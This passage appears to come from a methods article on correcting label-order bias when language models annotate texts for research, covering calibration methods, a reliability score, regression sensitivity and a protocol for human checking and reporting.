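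Such variation is plausible because the direction of the bias differed across the tasks Labruna and colleagues tested, and a collection of texts can be just as mixed. Permutation averaging handles this variation better because it measures each text under several orders. PriDe estimates a separate prior for each sampled text, so it is at least possible to check how much the priors differ. If they differ widely, their average is a poor correction.

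A rating scale could cause this kind of failure. If a model keeps treating 5 as the positive end after the list has been reversed, it leans towards 5 on positive texts and towards 1 on negative ones. Averaged over all the texts, its preference for either number may be small.

### A test of several corrections

Wang and colleagues measured label flips in ten recent models and also tested several corrections on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The table shows the average change from an ordinary joint prompt, in percentage points. The first three rows cover all five of their datasets, and the other rows cover only the three datasets with more than two labels.

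| Method | Label-order flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PriDe | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Contextual calibration | +3.3 | −2.9 |
| Averaging two label orders | Not reported | −1.1 |
| Comparing the text with one example at a time | +27.8 | −8.9 |
| Inserting the text into a ranked list of examples | +2.1 | −27.6 |
| Choosing the most similar example ("listwise-compare") | −18.1 | −0.7 |

The result for PriDe is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Wang and colleagues estimated the priors from ten texts under only two orders, natural and reversed. With three or five labels, the middle label keeps its number when the list is reversed, so the estimated preference for that number also reflects how many of the texts are neutral. Rotating the labels through every position would have avoided this. The 0.7-point change also has a standard deviation of 1.5, so PriDe may have had no effect.

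Averaging here meant taking the midpoint of the two numbered answers and rounding it. That makes sense on a rating scale, but on our list it would turn "interesting hypothesis" and "new finding" into "technical advance", because that label is listed halfway between them. Labels without a natural ranking need votes or averaged probabilities.

Listwise-compare did much better. It works as follows:

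1. Collect five labelled examples of each label and split them into five groups, with one example of each label per group.
2. Show the model one group with its numbers, along with the new text, and ask which example is closest to it in sentiment.
3. Repeat this for the other four groups and take the most common answer.
4. Do the same with the numbers reversed, translate the answers back and compare the two results.

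The flip rate must have fallen to about 3% or less on these three datasets. With the ordinary prompt it averaged 12.7% across all five, so it can't have averaged more than about 21% on these three, and it then fell by 18.1 points. The small average change in accuracy is less reassuring because its standard deviation was 7 points.

It is hard to tell why the method worked. Comparing the text with real examples may be easier than applying an abstract scale. But each result was also a vote over five prompts, while the ordinary prompt was used only once, and voting alone makes answers more stable. Wang and colleagues didn't test a vote over five ordinary prompts. The method takes five calls per text, or ten to check both orders, and it needs labelled examples. For our labels, we would ask the model which of three abstracts makes the kind of contribution most similar to the text's, and nobody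 appears to have tested that.

Wang and colleagues use "pointwise" for their ordinary prompt, which lists all the labels and asks about one text at a time. Their study doesn't test a separate question for each label, although the term might suggest that it does.

### Methods built for exam questions

Much of the research on order bias uses exam questions, whose options change from one question to the next. Choi and colleagues developed two methods for reducing the bias on such questions. The first, auxiliary option injection, adds "I don't know" to the options and then picks the most probable of the remaining ones. The added option is meant to take probability that would otherwise go to a letter the model favours when it is uncertain. The second, bias node pruning, compares the model's internal vectors for right and wrong answers to the same question under different orders. It then sets the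 weights that respond most strongly to the difference, about 0.002% of the model, to zero.

Together, the two methods raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school science questions from 52.3% to 65.3%. Those figures come from the probabilities of the answer letters, however. When the researchers let the unmodified model write its answer and matched the text to the options, it scored 65.7%, so for this model, changing how they read the answer helped as much as both corrections together. Adding "I don't know" is still easy to try and needs no log-probabilities. The version that uses written answers raised Claude 3 Haiku's score on the same questions from 65.3% to 71.4%.

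*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) uses order bias to make tests harder to pass by luck. It runs prompts without content to find which positions a model favours, then tends to put the right answer in other positions. In a preliminary experiment, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on exam questions fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when the right answers were in its least favoured positions. The method is useful for evaluating a model but not for labelling text, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

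Results from exam questions may not carry over to a fixed set of labels. In an exam, A stands for something different each time, so a consistent lean towards A must come from the letter or the position. If a labelling project never changes its list, A always means "interesting hypothesis", and a lean towards A could also be a lean towards that label. Only reordering the list can distinguish these causes. But a fixed set gives thousands of answers about the same few labels, enough to estimate a correction for each one.

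### Newer methods for a fixed set of labels

*A novel method for analyzing output variations from large language model* (2026) uses this. It collects each label's scores under every order (or under the five rotations when there are five labels) and fits a separate Gaussian mixture, a combination of bell curves, to each label's scores. It then uses the mixtures to calculate the probability that most orders would select each label. The method needs no human labels, but it takes as many calls as permutation averaging and requires the model's scores.

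The researchers tested the correction with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GLM-4 on eight sets of texts with fixed labels, including news topics and medical sentence pairs. They report that it consistently beat simple averaging, majority voting and PriDe on the medical pairs, with similar results on the general datasets. On medical exam questions it did only about as well as the alternatives, which fits the idea that the correction is easier to estimate when the label set is fixed. The abstract doesn't say how large the improvement was, but the data and code are public, so a team can check whether it justifies the extra step.

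A survey by He and colleagues describes several refinements of contextual calibration that replace "N/A" with something closer to real data. One uses random words from the texts, another has a model write artificial texts, and a third removes each worked example from the prompt in turn and tests the model on it. All of them apply one correction to every text, and He and colleagues warn that the correction needs re-estimating when the texts change. CalibraEval is designed for models that judge other models' answers. Without human labels, it learns a correction that makes the judgments agree across different orders.

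Distillation may be the most practical method in the survey for a large project. An expensive model labels some of the texts under every order, and a small model learns to reproduce the averaged probabilities in a single call. With three labels, which have six possible orders, and 2,000 training texts, this would take 12,000 calls to the expensive model, however many texts the small model later labels. The survey reports that small models with 330 million parameters outperformed the larger, biased models whose outputs they were trained on. Another method, PA-GRPO, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give the same answer under different orders, which requires access to the model's weights and much more computing power.

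### Choosing a remedy

For three or four labels, averaging over every order is probably the best way to correct a joint prompt. It takes a manageable number of runs, works without log-probabilities and is the only one of these corrections that guarantees the original order of the list makes no difference. For longer lists, the options are rotations, which leave some order effects in place, or separate questions, which remove order effects but also the comparison between labels. PriDe makes sense when there are too many texts to run each one several times and the sampled priors are similar.

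In the table, *K* is the number of labels. The guarantees leave aside small variations between identical runs.

| Remedy | Calls per text | Needs log-probabilities? | What it guarantees | Can the model compare labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over all orders | *K*! | No, votes also work | Same result whatever the original order | Yes |
| Averaging over rotations | *K* | No, votes also work | Same result if the original list is rotated, but not if it is reordered in other ways | Yes |
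| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1 + 0.05(*K* − 1) on average | Yes, or many sampled answers | Nothing | Yes |
| Contextual calibration | 1, plus about 3 per project | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
| Listwise-compare with five groups | 5, or 10 for both orders | No | Nothing | Yes, through examples |
| Adding "I don't know" | 1 | No | Nothing | Yes |
| Bias node pruning | 1, after changing the model | Yes, and the model's weights | Nothing | Yes |
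| Gaussian mixture | *K*! for up to four labels, *K* for five | Yes | Nothing proved | Yes |
| Separate questions | *K* | Yes, for rankings and thresholds | Each label's score is independent of the other labels and their order | No |

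## Using the labels in research

Researchers usually go on to count the labels, use them to compare groups or put them into a regression, and an order effect can change any of these results.

### Citations and contribution type

Li used the F1000 labels to ask whether technical advances attract fewer citations than new findings. Citation counts came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scientific publications. The regressions predicted the logarithm of one plus each paper's citations within three years (one was added because some papers had none), controlling for year and team size. Li ran them with the labels from the original prompt and again with the labels from each altered prompt.

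The table gives the coefficient for "technical advance" compared with "new finding", with the *p*-value in brackets:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.060 (0.615) | −0.446 (0.009) | −0.189 (0.196) |
| Option randomisation 1 | −0.322 (0.010) | −0.268 (0.076) | −0.127 (0.346) |
| Option randomisation 2 | −0.071 (0.594) | −0.396 (0.010) | −0.268 (0.060) |
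| Position randomisation 1 | −0.255 (0.023) | −0.341 (0.026) | −0.185 (0.202) |
| Position randomisation 2 | +0.045 (0.739) | −0.322 (0.041) | −0.100 (0.520) |

A coefficient of −0.060 means about 6% fewer citations, and −0.322 means about 28% fewer. With the 8B model, a researcher would report no clear difference using the original list, but a significant penalty for technical advances using the first reordering. The 70B model's coefficient stayed negative under all four reorderings, which gave 24% to 33% fewer citations, compared with 36% fewer for the original list.

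Li reports that 8 of 15 altered prompts changed the significance level. That count includes two results from the reversed question, and also changes such as a *p*-value going from 0.009 to 0.026, which few readers would treat as a different finding. Three of the 12 reorderings moved the *p*-value across 0.05, two of them with the 8B model.

The *p*-values imply standard errors of about 0.12, 0.17 and 0.15 for the three original coefficients. All but one of the 12 reordered coefficients fall inside the original 95% confidence intervals, but those intervals account only for the choice of papers. The papers and their citations were the same every time, so the changes came from the labels and add to the usual uncertainty.

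For the 8B model, the five coefficients in the table have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the five orders are treated as a random sample, the combined standard error is √(0.12² + 0.15²), or 0.19, which is more than 50% larger than the reported 0.12. For the two larger models, the standard deviation is about 0.07, and including it raises the standard errors by only about 0.01.

The reversed question, which asked what was *not* the main contribution, gave coefficients of −1.206 (*p* = 0.005) for the 8B model, −0.071 (*p* = 0.690) for the 70B model and +0.038 (*p* = 0.793) for the 405B model. For the two smaller models, these are the largest changes in the study. Like the flip rates, they provide little information about the effect of order.

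Li did not run the regression on the expert labels, although every paper had an expert label. Without that comparison, nobody can tell which coefficient is closest to the truth. The 70B model's result is fairly stable, but it could be consistently wrong.

### Li's reliability score

Li's reliability score is meant to find the texts whose labels a researcher shouldn't trust. For *k* labels with normalised probabilities *p*ᵢ, the score is *R* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*k* *p*ᵢ).

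One of Li's examples is a paper that simulates predators and prey. The experts called it a new finding, and the 405B model gave it 0.117 for "interesting hypothesis", 0.384 for "technical advance" and 0.498 for "new finding". The score is

0.117 × ln(0.351) + 0.384 × ln(1.152) + 0.498 × ln(1.494) = −0.12 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.13

Li sorts the scores into four bands:

| Score | Reliability | Probabilities at the bottom of the band |
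|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | High | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 0.36 to 0.7 | Moderate | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 |
| 0.06 to 0.36 | Low | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Below 0.06 | Very low | Three equal probabilities |

These thresholds make sense only for three labels, because the highest possible score with *k* labels is ln *k*. With two labels the maximum is 0.69, so even a certain answer would fall below the "high" band. With 24 labels, a text whose top label has a probability of 0.50, with the rest spread evenly, scores 0.92 and counts as highly reliable. With three labels, the same top probability scores 0.06. Dividing by ln *k* puts every score between 0 and 1 but doesn't solve the problem, since these two texts would still score 0.29 and 0.05.

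A tie between two labels causes more trouble. If the model gives two of the three labels 0.50 each and rules out the third, the score is 0.41, or "moderate", even though a slight bias from the list order could change the text's label.

Such ties may be common in Li's data. For the 405B model, the median score of "technical advance" papers was 0.42, but only 3.7% of them scored 0.36 or less. Nearly half therefore scored between 0.36 and 0.42, the range expected if the model gave "technical advance" and one other label about the same probability of "yes". Li doesn't publish the individual probabilities, so this is a guess, but anyone who uses the score should also look at the gap between the top two labels.

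The score measures how decisive the probabilities are, not whether the label is right. The model labelled the predator paper correctly with a score of only 0.13. A model that always gave 0.90 to "new finding" and 0.05 to each of the other labels would score 0.70 on every text, so a bias towards one label can look like reliability. Because the score uses normalised probabilities, three firm "No" answers can also look decisive. For example, raw probabilities of 0.02, 0.002 and 0.002 give a score of 0.53.

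### Whether uncertainty predicts flips and errors

The score is untested for the purpose Li gives it, because Li doesn't report whether papers with low scores flipped or were mislabelled more often than papers with high scores. The 8B model had the most low scores and the highest flip rates, but that compares three models, not the 816 papers.

Related measures do predict flips. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that order changed the answer more often when the probabilities from asking about each option separately were less certain. Order mostly affected which of its few top-ranked options the model chose. With 20 options, Qwen3-8B's top three held 99.9% of the probability for 83% of the questions in one dataset and 93% in another. Li's score would be about 1.9 or more for all of these questions, even if the top three tied, so they would all count as highly reliable.

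No confidence cutoff catches every answer that changes with order. In *Maya a1*, among the fifth of questions on which the Laya classifier was most confident, 2.6% of answers still changed with order.

Uncertainty is less useful for finding errors. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gave a model multiple-choice questions with the options in several orders. When the most common answer changed with the order, accuracy was about 44%, so a changed answer is a useful warning. But when the model gave the same wrong answer in every order, its average confidence was still between 0.65 and 0.89, depending on how the researchers obtained it. A check that looks only for changed answers or low confidence will miss these errors.

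### Order among the other sources of variation

Order is one of many choices that can change a finding. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and with every set of model labels. One hypothesis was that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels created a significant difference, hid one or reversed its direction.

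Conclusions based on the models' labels were wrong in 31% of cases for the best models and 50% for the smallest, which was hardly better than random labels (53%). These figures average the error rate for hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and the rate for those where they didn't. The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest near the significance threshold, where changing a few labels can change the result.

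Baumann and colleagues varied the model and the prompt but did not measure label order separately, so their 31% to 50% range is not an estimate of the harm done by order. They also removed the texts on which human annotators disagreed, which are probably the ones where order matters most. The best models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now well behind the leading ones.

They also found that a researcher could deliberately produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, by picking from the available models and prompts. Label order gives the researcher another choice. Li's 8B model gave *p*-values from 0.010 to 0.739 when only the order of the labels changed.

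The wording of a prompt can matter more than the order of the labels. For *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for sorting 500 questions into six types. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across these prompts. The best and worst prompts list the six labels in the same order, so order can't explain the gap. Taking a majority vote over ten prompts raised the agreement between repeated labellings from about 0.71 to 0.95, though Liu warns that voting can also reinforce a consistent mistake. A team that already averages over several label orders could use a different wording with each one, without running the model more times. It would need a separate test to measure the effect of order alone.

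The order of criteria within a joint prompt also affects the scores. In a second experiment on its business description, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* rearranged the ten criteria in the joint prompt. All ten of GPT-4o's scores shifted significantly, by up to about 11 points out of 100. With GPT-5, five scores shifted significantly, and none by more than 4.5 points. GPT-5 was more stable here, but a test on one description is too little to show how much more stable it would be elsewhere.

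### More texts or more orders

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows why a larger collection of texts doesn't solve the problem. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In a simulation based on language models' scores for pairs of chatbot answers, the target was the average over three judging models and five prompts. The 95% confidence intervals from one model and one prompt did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time, because more data narrowed the interval around a value that the choice of model and prompt had already shifted.

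Messing's method separates the variance from each source in a small pilot. In the safety application, the choice of model that did the judging contributed 43.8% of the variance, and the prompt wording on its own under 0.5%. Messing doesn't separate out label order, but the same approach works for it. In its simplest form, the standard error of a label's share is

SE = √(*σ*²ₜ/*N* + *σ*²ₒ/*V*)

where *σ*ₜ is the variation between texts, *σ*ₒ is the variation in the share between label orders, *N* is the number of texts and *V* is the number of orders averaged.

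As an invented example, suppose 20% of 2,000 papers get the label "technical advance", and a pilot shows that this share varies between label orders with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The usual standard error is 0.9 points, but including the variation between orders raises it to 3.1. Doubling the number of papers leaves it at 3.1, while averaging over three orders lowers it to 1.9. If a team averages over all six possible orders of three labels, order adds nothing to the standard error, because there are no other orders the team could have chosen.

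### A working protocol

1. **Fix the choices in advance.** Write down the label definitions, the model version, the prompt, the label orders and the rule for combining them before looking at any regression. If the prompt needs changes after the pilot, make them before labelling the full collection.
2. **Pilot both formats on a human-labelled sample.** Compare the joint prompt with separate questions on accuracy and on how common each label appears. Check too whether errors or flips are more frequent in one of the groups the study will compare, such as large teams and small ones. Errors that differ between groups can bias a regression even when overall accuracy is high.
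3. **Label the collection and mark the unstable texts.** With a joint prompt, these are the texts whose label changes with the order. Separate questions have no order flips, so mark the texts with a score near the threshold or with two labels almost tied for first place.
4. **Send the unstable texts to human coders, along with a random sample of the stable ones.** Li recommends a similar split based on the reliability score. The stable sample is essential because it is the only way to find errors that the model makes under every order. The coders shouldn't see the model's labels.
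5. **Carry the remaining error into the estimates**, with a correction such as the one below.
6. **Repeat the main analysis under each order** and report all the results, not only the average.

If there are more unstable texts than the coders can handle, a stronger model can label some of them. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports that keeping a cheap model's confident labels and sending the remaining texts to a language model worked as well as using the language model for everything. People then need to check a random sample of the stronger model's labels too.

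### Correcting the estimate

Replacing the model's labels with human ones wherever they exist is not enough, because most of the stable texts have no human label. Design-based supervised learning, one of the methods that Baumann and colleagues tested, uses the coded texts to estimate the errors in the rest. Each text gets a corrected value

*ỹ* = *ŷ* + (*s*/*π*)(*y* − *ŷ*)

where *ŷ* is the model's label (1 if the label applies, 0 if not), *y* is the human label, *s* is 1 if a human coded the text and 0 if not, and *π* is the chance that the text had of being selected for coding. The regression then uses *ỹ* in place of the model's label. Every text must have some chance of selection, so coding only the unstable texts would break the method.

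Here is an invented example with 1,000 papers, of which 160 are unstable. Coders judge all 160 and a random tenth of the 840 stable ones:

| | Unstable papers | Stable papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 160 | 840 |
| Model says "technical advance" | 40 | 140 |
| Papers coded | 160 | 84 |
| Advances the model missed, among those coded | 25 | 3 |
| Papers wrongly called advances, among those coded | 10 | 1 |
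| Correction | +15 | +2 × 10 = +20 |

The model labeled 180 papers as technical advances. The correction adds 15 for the unstable papers and 20 for the stable ones, which brings the total to 215, or 21.5%. Checking only the unstable papers would have given 195. The stable papers contribute more to the correction, even though the model is far more accurate on them, because there are so many of them. The estimate is rough because it rests on four errors among 84 papers, and its 95% interval runs from about 17.8% to 25.2%. Coding more of the stable papers would narrow the interval.

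Concentrating human labeling on uncertain texts may not improve the final analysis much. Baumann and colleagues selected texts at random, by the model's lowest stated confidence, and by a rule that learned where the model made errors, and found only minor differences. Corrections brought false positives down to about the intended 5% in some cases, but also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any combination with model labels. A team with that many human labels should also report the result from those labels alone.

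*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping a model's full probabilities, instead of reducing them to one label, improves regressions that use human labels for correction.

*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) warns that errors in how researchers define a concept bias the estimates even after correction. If the coders and the model both count new software as a technical advance, but the researcher's theory excludes it, comparing the coders' labels with the model's won't reveal the error.

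### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the labelling and to see how far the results depend on order. For the example above, a methods section could say (with further invented figures):

> We labelled 1,000 abstracts with [model and version] on [dates], using the prompt in the appendix. As planned in advance, we used all six orders of the three labels and averaged the probabilities. Reversing the original list changed 11.2% of labels, compared with 3.1% when we repeated the same prompt. In all, 160 abstracts changed label under at least one order. The share of technical advances ranged from 16.4% to 19.8% across the orders and was 18.0% after averaging. Two coders, who did not see the model's labels, judged those 160 abstracts and a random 84 of the other 840. The corrected share of technical advances is 21.5% (95% interval 17.8% to 25.2%). The appendix gives flip rates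 for each label and the regression results under each order.

A study that uses separate questions should report the exact question for each label, how it obtained the probabilities, and each threshold with the sample used to set it. It should also report the share of texts for which no label passed the threshold and the share for which more than one did. The data files should include the raw probabilities and all the human labels, so that others can try a different threshold or correction without rerunning the model.
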